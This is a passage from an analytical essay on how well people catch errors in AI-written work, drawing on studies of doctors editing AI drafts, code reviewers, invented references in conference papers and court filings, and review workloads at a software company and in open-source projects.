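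The experiment had no comparison group that checked human-written replies or answered the same messages from scratch, and some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That may be right, but every doctor saw the same mix, so the experiment can't test it. Errors also weren't rare, at four in 18 drafts, compared with about one in 100 for the cancers that radiologists missed during normal work.

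In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although all but one of the doctors had sent at least one reply with an error.

In real clinics, doctors seem to rely on drafts less. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing first. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues covering 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying, and sent longer replies. In the examples, they kept the AI's pleasantries but changed the substance.

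Patients may therefore receive fewer faulty replies than the simulation implies, because discarded drafts never reach them. But these figures show how much doctors used and edited the drafts, not how many errors they missed. Biro and colleagues found that edited replies often still contain the original error.

### A treatment that nobody gave

A study from a hospital in Seoul had a better result and also compared AI drafts with human work. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency doctors to write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, the doctors edited AI drafts for the same cases, produced by a small model that the hospital can run on its own computers.

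The researchers found one invented passage and six omissions in the 50 drafts. The invented passage recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Five of the six doctors catching the error is encouraging, but it was only one error. Even if the six were typical of emergency doctors, the result would be consistent with a true catch rate for this passage anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. The doctors had also written notes about the same patients shortly before, so they may well have remembered that there was no splint. A doctor who treated the patient would know this too, but a colleague on the next shift might not.

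Song and colleagues checked whether the handwritten notes contained what the drafts had left out. In 21 of 36 cases the notes lacked it too, which the researchers take as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. It could also mean that people and the AI tend to forget the same things. The audit did not cover whether the doctors put the missing items back when they edited the drafts, so it gives a catch rate for an invention but not for omissions.

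Three other emergency doctors then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which.

| Note | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| AI draft, unedited | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| AI draft, edited by a doctor | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

The AI drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes on everything except conciseness. Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct, so the doctors may have removed some accurate and useful details. But the differences are small, and the raters agreed only modestly about correctness (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also saw each AI draft six times. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more useful than the handwritten ones,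 but no longer clearly better on the other three measures.

The median time to write a note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. So for this task, checking a draft took less than half as long as writing, and the result was at least as good.

### Code with an AI label

Most of the experiments on code vary only what reviewers believe about its author. The largest is the one with 385 developers mentioned earlier, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026). Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers measured under-compliance (rejecting a correct revision) as well as over-compliance.

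Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions (over-compliance) more often when the code was more complex. An AI label had no clear effect on over-compliance, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Complexity may have made errors harder to spot, or it may have made reviewers more willing to accept revisions in general. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires knowing how often reviewers rejected correct revisions.

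A modest effect of the label could still have gone unnoticed. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people judged one under each label. Acceptance rates would then have had to differ by around 14 percentage points between labels to stand out clearly from chance.

The result for complexity may matter more for AI code than the result for labels. In SlopCodeBench, the share of a program's complexity found in its most complicated functions was twice as high for agents' programs as for established human projects. If that holds for everyday work, AI code could be harder to review even though reviewers treat it no differently. Singh and colleagues didn't test this.

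In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations, who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the label on different passages, so the researchers could compare how people read the same lines with and without it.

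Participants looked at labeled code for longer. The label made little difference for very short passages. It added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that otherwise took 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex 25-line one. The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly.

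We don't know whether the extra time helped participants find more faults. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score how many each participant found, and they told participants in advance that their performance wouldn't be assessed. They also removed code that depended on other files, which ruled out contradictions between files. Yet some participants said they expect AI mistakes in how pieces of code work together, not in the pieces themselves.

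The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants used the prompt as a statement of requirements and compared the code with it. This gave them a description of the code's purpose, which the code alone doesn't provide.

In an earlier study, *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 developers had to check and repair code that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had actually written. Rahman and colleagues describe these participants as students. Half of them knew where the code came from, and the others often didn't recognize it as AI-written.

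Those who knew did better, but with 14 people in each group, the benefit is uncertain. They also had a higher workload and relied more on Copilot. Their better performance seems to conflict with the finding that labels have no effect, but the tasks were different. Tang and colleagues' participants could search and rewrite the code, while those in the larger experiment decided whether to accept a revision.

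In an older experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when the supposed author was a machine. But the machine was a repair tool that predates large language models, and rejecting more code doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors.

### What reviewers say and what they do

In surveys, reviewers say they are much stricter with AI than the label experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when they are still uncertain about a pull request at the end of a review. 
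Some 19.4% said they would block approval if a human wrote the change, and 43.9% said they would if AI wrote it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar gap for changes that have already passed automated tests. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the change without further explanation if AI wrote it, while 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and asked about an explanation from a human, so the researchers treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

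People who work directly with an AI tool may be less careful than such answers imply. Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers paired with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them than programmers in human pairs. Sven Apel's team at the university says the programmers working with AI assumed the code would work as intended. In a 47-participant experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure. These participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished change, so the results may not apply to a reviewer who had no part in writing it.

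Acceptance rates in real projects don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and another in which they accepted those from Claude and Codex more often. These rates depend partly on how good the code was, and reviewers may also have rejected sound code out of distrust or accepted flawed code through carelessness. Most pull requests from agents get no human review.

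### Invented references and court cases

Outside experiments, the clearest evidence of errors that reviewers missed is references to works that don't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, an AI detection company, which scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero's program flagged references it couldn't trace, and its staff checked these and confirmed that 100 were invented. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of the papers scanned.

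Each of these papers had three to five expert reviewers, so 159 to 265 reviews did not stop the errors. Some of the references may have been added after review, because authors revise accepted papers before publication.

Naito cites a study in which about one in 20 papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security (a computer security conference) in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. That is about five times GPTZero's share, even though GPTZero counted papers with even one such reference. The studies cover different sets of papers and may use different standards for what counts as invented, so the true share is uncertain.

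Invented references are also increasing in other fields of computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked all papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

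Not every strange reference comes from AI. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as invented. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a USENIX Security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT, that cites a paper missing from the proceedings where it was supposedly published.

These counts don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because they include only the errors that got through. If 106 papers with invented references would have been accepted at NeurIPS without any check on references, reviewers caught half of them, but if the number was 53, they caught none. Nobody has counted the invented references in papers that reviewers rejected, and reviewers may have rejected many of those papers for other reasons.

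An invented reference is also an error in a single part of the paper, so a reviewer can find it by searching for one title, without reading the rest. But checking 50 references takes 50 searches, and reviewers usually have more pressing questions, such as whether the method works. The misses therefore suggest that reviewers seldom look up references, not that invented ones are hard to recognize. They are little evidence of how well the same reviewers notice that a paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its results.

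Courts have missed invented sources as well. Naito describes a case where a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that don't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeals court later canceled. The lawyer and the trial court both had a duty to get the law right, but evidently neither checked the citations.

Naito adds that courts have issued a growing number of decisions about fabricated cases in lawyers' filings. Those decisions mostly cover errors that someone caught, because a court can't write about a fake case that nobody noticed, while scans of published papers find only errors that reviewers missed. Comparing the two would make judges look much more careful than scientists, even if both caught the same share. Judges may still have an advantage, since the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check the citations.

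### Papers that editors turned away

Editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal, seem to have accepted little AI-written work. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. They report that editors rejected nearly all papers with AI-driven writing. Deputy editors turned down many of these papers before any reviewer saw them.

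This is evidence that experienced readers can judge a whole piece of work. An editor can reject a paper that adds nothing to its field without finding a wrong sentence in it. The reviewers who missed invented references may have been equally good at judging whole papers, because a paper with a fake reference can still make a real contribution.

The editors had some help from the writing itself, because heavily AI-written papers tended to be harder to read. The readability of submissions fell by 1.28 standard deviations on a common measure over the period, and these papers accounted for nearly all of the decline. This fits the finding from preprints that complex writing now goes with lower quality when authors use AI.

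Leading journals reject most submissions, so a high rejection rate for AI-written papers is less striking than it sounds. The authors most likely to use AI for writing were newcomers to the journal and teams from institutions outside English-speaking countries, who might have had more difficulty even without AI. Pangram also checks only the writing, so it would miss an analysis done by AI in a paper with a human-written abstract. Finally, Gartenberg and colleagues have no independent list of which papers were flawed, so they can't say how many good papers the editors rejected or how many bad ones they accepted.

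The editors' success also has a cost. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and Gartenberg and colleagues consider the current system unsustainable.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Reviewers can also reject work that is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics and graded them against solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web.

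The AI's score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the original solutions. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions. In each of these cases, the AI's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

The researchers found these errors because the AI's answers differed from the experts'. If the AI and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct, and nobody would have had a reason to check it again.

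Expert-written answers to older physics tests contain many more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. The auditors attributed 86 problems to the test, four to the grader and eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. In a second test, on the physics of solids and liquids, 30 of the 50 questions had errors, and correcting them raised the model's score from 61% to 87%.

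When a reviewer disagrees with an accurate AI system, it is therefore often the reviewer who is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average, only the AI will be right in 19 (95% of the 20 the reviewer gets wrong) and only the reviewer will be right in four (80% of the five the AI gets wrong). A reviewer who always insists on their own answer would correct four errors and introduce 19.

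The physics experts could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation, but people who disagree about whether a slide misses the point can't do that. The physics results also concern answer keys that experts wrote before seeing the AI's work, so they don't measure how often an expert who reads an AI's full argument would wrongly reject it.

The studies of doctors and developers cover this kind of mistake in less depth. Singh and colleagues defined and measured under-compliance, and the ratings of the emergency notes suggest that doctors' edits made some drafts slightly worse. But the published summaries of the patient-message experiment discuss only the four faulty drafts. Any errors the doctors introduced into the 14 sound drafts would also count against the review.

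### Comparisons that are still missing

To find out whether AI's errors are harder to catch than people's, researchers would need work that AI really wrote, similar work by people, and a list of the errors in both. The table shows how close the main studies come to having all three.

| Study | Did AI write the material? | Comparison | Whole-level errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Not tested, only the label varied | Human label | Not separated |
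| Khojah and colleagues | No | Same code without the AI label | Clashes between files excluded |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Same source, but participants not told | Not separated |
| Biro and colleagues | Yes | None | Two of the four errors, both omissions |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Notes by the same doctors | Six omissions, but no catch rate |
| Scans for invented references | Probably, in most cases | None | None |
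| Gartenberg and colleagues | Estimated from the abstracts | Papers with little AI writing | No list of errors |

Only the last study and the one from Seoul compare AI-written material with human-written material, and neither compares the share of errors reviewers catch in each. METR's blind comparison of AI-written and human-written pull requests doesn't either, because METR had no list of the errors in those pull requests.

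The label experiments test only whether people treat work differently when they believe AI made it. Their results suggest that an AI label doesn't make reviewers careless, but they don't show how hard AI's errors are to find.

None of these studies compares catch rates for part-level and whole-level errors in a way that could show a difference. The study of patient messages comes closest, with two omissions and two ordinary errors. The two novelists who looked for planted contradictions in AI-written stories had the lowest catch rate for whole-level errors, about half the doctors' rate. But the stories were far longer than a reply to a patient and the novelists earned very little for each, so the length or the pay may explain the lower rate. The stories also had no planted errors that could be found within one sentence, so there is no part-level rate to compare.

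An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same reviewers AI-written and human-written reports of equal length, with a known number of errors of each kind. Suppose these were the results:

| Reports | Part-level errors caught | Whole-level errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 60% | 20% |
| Written by people | 60% | 40% |

In this invented example, whole-level errors are harder to catch in both kinds of report. But the gap is 40 percentage points for AI reports and 20 for human ones, so something about the AI reports makes their whole-level errors harder to see. If both rows showed 60% and 20%, the difficulty would come from whole-level errors themselves, whoever made them.

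## Who has to do the extra reviewing, and what gives way?

The person who saves time with AI is often not the one who has to check the work. Suppose an analyst used to spend three hours on a report that his manager could read in 20 minutes. With AI he finishes in half an hour, but she needs two hours to find the point, check the figures and ask for what is missing. He saves two and a half hours and she loses an hour and 40 minutes, so the company still gains 50 minutes. But if three managers each have to review the report this way, the company loses two and a half hours overall.

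### Work passed on to colleagues

The best-known figures on this transfer concern workslop, AI work that only looks finished. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,150 US desk workers, which the company ran with the Stanford Social Media Lab. 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and each case took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes. BetterUp estimates that this is about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work. By those figures, workslop wastes time overall even if the sender spent none on it.

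The researchers used these times and the respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month per affected employee. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates that a company with 10,000 workers, 40% of them affected, would lose about $9 million a year (10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12).

These figures rest on people's own estimates of which work came from AI and how long they spent repairing it, and annoyance may have made the time seem longer. They also cover only bad cases, so they don't show whether AI saves time overall. BetterUp sells staff development services to companies that want more from AI, which gives it a reason to present the problem as large.

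Workslop passes most often between colleagues at the same level, who account for just under half of it, according to Fortune (2025). In the same report, 18% of respondents received it from people who report to them and 16% from managers or others above them. But only people with direct reports can receive work from one, so the 18% may understate how much managers get. Senders and recipients also overlap, since 53% of employees admitted sending workslop at least some of the time.

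### Whether the load moves to experienced developers

Open-source software gives a clearer view of who reviews what, because the records are public. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened after June 2021, when GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the release to a year after it. They estimated Copilot's effect as

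(change in supported languages) − (change in other languages)

so that anything affecting all projects equally, such as a holiday, cancels out.

Projects in the supported languages had 17.7% more added lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more changes after submitting them. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of lower quality, although stricter reviewers would also increase it.

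After the release, core developers, the quarter of contributors who had been most active before it, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests but made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. This fits the idea that AI lets newcomers write more while experienced people do the checking.

But the extra reviewing is probably too small to explain why core developers wrote less. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to be very long to displace that much work. The researchers also found no clear difference between core developers and other contributors in the change in pull requests opened, so the drop in commits may be partly because core developers saved their work less often.

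The evidence on reviewing is also weaker than the headline suggests. The difference between core and other contributors was significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large up to one time in ten. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot. In 2021, Copilot only suggested code as people typed. A coding agent that opens whole pull requests could add far more reviewing, but we can't tell how much from this study.

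### Sign-off rules and overloaded volunteers

Company rules may assign some of the extra reviewing to senior staff. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes an internal email and briefing that the Financial Times obtained after a series of outages at Amazon. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

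Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The case is therefore poor evidence that large companies have adopted sign-off rules.

Suppose such a rule applied to a team of eight junior and two senior engineers, where each junior opens five pull requests a week and each request takes a senior 15 minutes to check. Each senior would spend five hours a week on approvals. If AI doubled the number of requests, that would rise to ten hours, unless the seniors checked less carefully.

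Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't limit their workload by restricting who submits work. Xu and colleagues describe how cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty program in January 2026. The program invited outsiders to report security flaws, and AI-generated reports had taken up reviewers' attention without leading to anything useful. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions have also taken up core developers' time in some projects, and that engineers inside companies sometimes have to help colleagues who have used AI to build incomplete solutions.

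These accounts show that the problem occurs, but the maintainers who speak up are probably the worst affected. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News in which friction over reviews was one of three main themes. The researchers selected posts about low-quality AI content, so complaints were to be expected.

### Effort that the author leaves out

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports a survey of 239 practitioners, probably the same people as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, since the two papers share authors and their samples match. Respondents' willingness to review a pull request depended on whether a person had limited the change to a clear task, explained why the project needed it, tested it beyond the automatic checks, answered questions, and agreed to maintain the code after it was merged. They didn't reject pull requests simply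 because AI had written them.

The researchers call the work left over when these things are missing "reviewability debt". It is separate from whether the code is correct. For example, a page without its own login check may be safe because the whole site requires a login, but if the author doesn't say so, the reviewer has to find out.

Many projects now have rules that put this work back on the person submitting the code. The paper cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Such rules may spare experienced reviewers some effort, but a survey of practitioners' opinions can't show how much.

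### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of what happens to reviewing comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

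The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had other causes, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times.

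The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical pull request was also longer, so the amount of code per reviewer may have more than tripled.

Over the study, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review (one with a human comment) fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent approval stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

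These percentages don't show that the number of substantive reviews increased. The table applies the percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the percentages and the growth figures don't start from exactly the same date.

| Human review | At the start | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
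| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers evidently kept doing about as much careful work as before. Most of the added code got a silent approval or no human review, although an AI system must have reviewed at least half of the code that no human did.

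The AI label itself doesn't seem to have made reviewers careless. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review. So the thinner reviewing probably came from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews, not from trust in AI-written code. That fits the label experiments, in which calling code AI-written had little effect on how critically people judged it.

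Careful review also became slower. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from the first commit. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because fewer of them had a substantive review.

He and colleagues don't show whether senior reviewers took on more of this load than others, because they break down results by seniority only for the people writing code. Among those people, adopting AI raised output by 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for senior engineers and 86% for managers, though the differences among the engineering levels could be due to chance. The extra code therefore didn't come mainly from juniors, whereas in the Copilot study it seems to have.

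### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, declined slightly after developers adopted AI. Developers made 1.4 times as many reverts but opened 1.8 times as many pull requests. If less careful reviewing had let many more serious faults through, the share of reverts should have risen. The share of pull requests that were eventually merged stayed roughly flat, but this is weaker evidence about quality because reviewers had become more lenient.

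This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the data can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Many of the earlier reviews may have caught few serious faults, so losing them did little harm. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults instead, or the code may have improved.

Revert counts also miss many of the problems that careful review is meant to catch. Programmers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Nobody will revert a page with a missing login check until someone notices that the check is missing. If code gradually becomes harder to change, as in SlopCodeBench, there may be no single change to undo. A rising volume of changes also makes the revert rate look lower, because programmers often undo a change some time after making it, and reverts of last month's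 changes are then counted as a share of this month's larger total.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at repairs. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the total, but the company's data don't show whether these were old bugs or new ones. After merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week. But they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they may have just been busier. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

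The company had many new projects and unlimited AI tools, so its results may be unusual. Adopting AI barely helped in projects created before 2022.

### Reviews in public projects

Public projects also leave much AI-written code without visible review, but they often treat human code the same way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI systems did many of the other reviews, so only 16% showed any sign of human involvement.

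That low rate seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with who wrote the code. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in the review of 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human ones. The researchers also counted a silent approval as no review, because their data didn't let them tell the two apart. By that standard, the company in He and colleagues' study reviewed only 39% of its pull requests at the start.

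Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on human pull requests. A count of comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public projects from 224 organizations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans stayed at about 80% for those with no detectable AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it.

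The biggest difference was for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. Forty-two accounts had at least 300 merged in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later. In projects that were active throughout, the later rate was 40%, so part of the fall came from changes in which projects were in the data.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments for each line of code. By mid-2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. But regular contributors with signs of AI use submitted about three times as much code as before (a median rise of 202%). At 36% as many comments per line, three times as much code would get about 1.1 times as many comments. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of pull requests, but here, as at the company,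 people seem to have written about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

Fewer comments per line could also mean the code needed fewer. Much AI use leaves no trace, so the "other" pull requests probably include AI-written code. The data cover only public projects, while AI companies do their most important work in private. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose testing whether the people responsible for such work can explain it.

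### More code but few more releases

If teams don't cut back on checks, work can pile up before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

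| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every step from writing code to releasing a product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step needs both the previous step's output and human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. The higher the value, the more easily code can make up for a lack of effort.

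To see what 0.25 implies, take a single step in which code and human effort matter equally:

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

*A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort spent reviewing and finishing it, and *Y* is the output. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output to only 1.21. Ten times the code raises it to 1.26, and more code can't raise it above that. The equal weights are for illustration, but the ceiling exists for any weights.

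The model fits the pattern, but that doesn't prove that reviewing is what holds releases back. People also have to decide what to build, test it, and prepare it for users. A team may release software once a month no matter how much it has written, so a release with three times as many new features still counts as one. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, also explains that the researchers didn't estimate the effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software directly.

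Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. That could mean many of the new apps were poor, or that people take time to discover them.

In contrast, code didn't get stuck in review at the company that doubled its output. The company merged three times as many pull requests with 50% more reviewers by accepting that many would get less human attention. A team that produces more than its reviewers can handle can let work wait, check it less thoroughly or find other ways to check it. If it does either of the last two, its merge count will look like a success even if quality has fallen.

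### When volume and missed faults both rise

The number of faults that get past review is

*N* × *f* × *m*

where *N* is the number of drafts, *f* is the share that are faulty and *m* is the share of faulty drafts that reviewers miss. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 drafts, 2% of them faulty, and misses 30% of the faulty ones. Of 20 faulty drafts, 6 get through. If AI doubles the number of drafts and hurried reviewers miss 60% of the faulty ones, 24 of 40 get through.

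| Drafts | Faulty | Share missed | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 60% | 24 |

The number of faults that get through quadruples even though AI's drafts are no worse than the old ones. To bring that number back to 6, the share of faulty drafts would have to fall from 2% to 0.5%. As a share of all drafts, however, the faults that get through would rise only from 0.6% to 1.2%. If people later revert half of these, the share of reverted drafts rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, which is hard to see on a chart if the rate normally varies by that much from month to month.

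The change may still be worthwhile, because the team produces 980 more sound drafts along with the 18 more faults. It is worthwhile if one fault does less harm than about 54 sound drafts do good. A typo in a newsletter surely does less harm than that, but a page that exposes customers' records may do more.

The 60% miss rate is the least certain number here. It is possible, since doctors missed two-thirds of faulty drafts in the experiment with patients' messages. But none of the workload studies measured how many faults reviewers missed before and after workload rose. He et al. show that reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code, which makes a higher miss rate plausible but doesn't establish it.

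### What juniors still learn

Reviewing also teaches people to program. A junior developer writes something, a senior one explains what is wrong with it, and after some years the junior can review other people's work. If an agent writes the code and another AI system reviews it, the junior may miss both the practice and the feedback, and the company may later lack people who can check a whole system.

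Some experimental evidence suggests that developers lose skills when they don't write code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers also need to be able to read and debug code. Shen told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen their thinking instead of avoiding it, so the harm may depend on how they use it.

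The wider evidence is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which combines studies of programmers, describes earlier findings as fragmented and often inconsistent. It also notes that AI can help beginners understand unfamiliar code. In the Copilot study, the least active contributors became more active, which may have given them extra practice.

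The evidence that developers lose feedback is weaker. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer got human comments on about 8 of 21 pull requests a month at first and on about 9 of 44 at the end. The share with comments roughly halved, but developers got feedback about as often as before. They may learn less from a comment on code that an agent wrote, though, especially if they pass the comment on to the agent. He and colleagues also don't report separate figures for juniors.

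Newcomers to open-source projects may be losing more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that some respondents changed how they mentor people when they couldn't tell whether a person was behind the code. It also cites a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 projects, which merged work from one-time contributors about 18% less often than the researchers would have expected without AI. Such rejections can drive learners away. In an older survey the paper cites, about 30% of people whose contributions weren't accepted said this had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

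None of these studies follows juniors long enough to show what kind of reviewers they become. Shen and Tamkin tested how well people learned one library, which is much narrower than knowing a company's software well enough to notice that a page lacks its login check.

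## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

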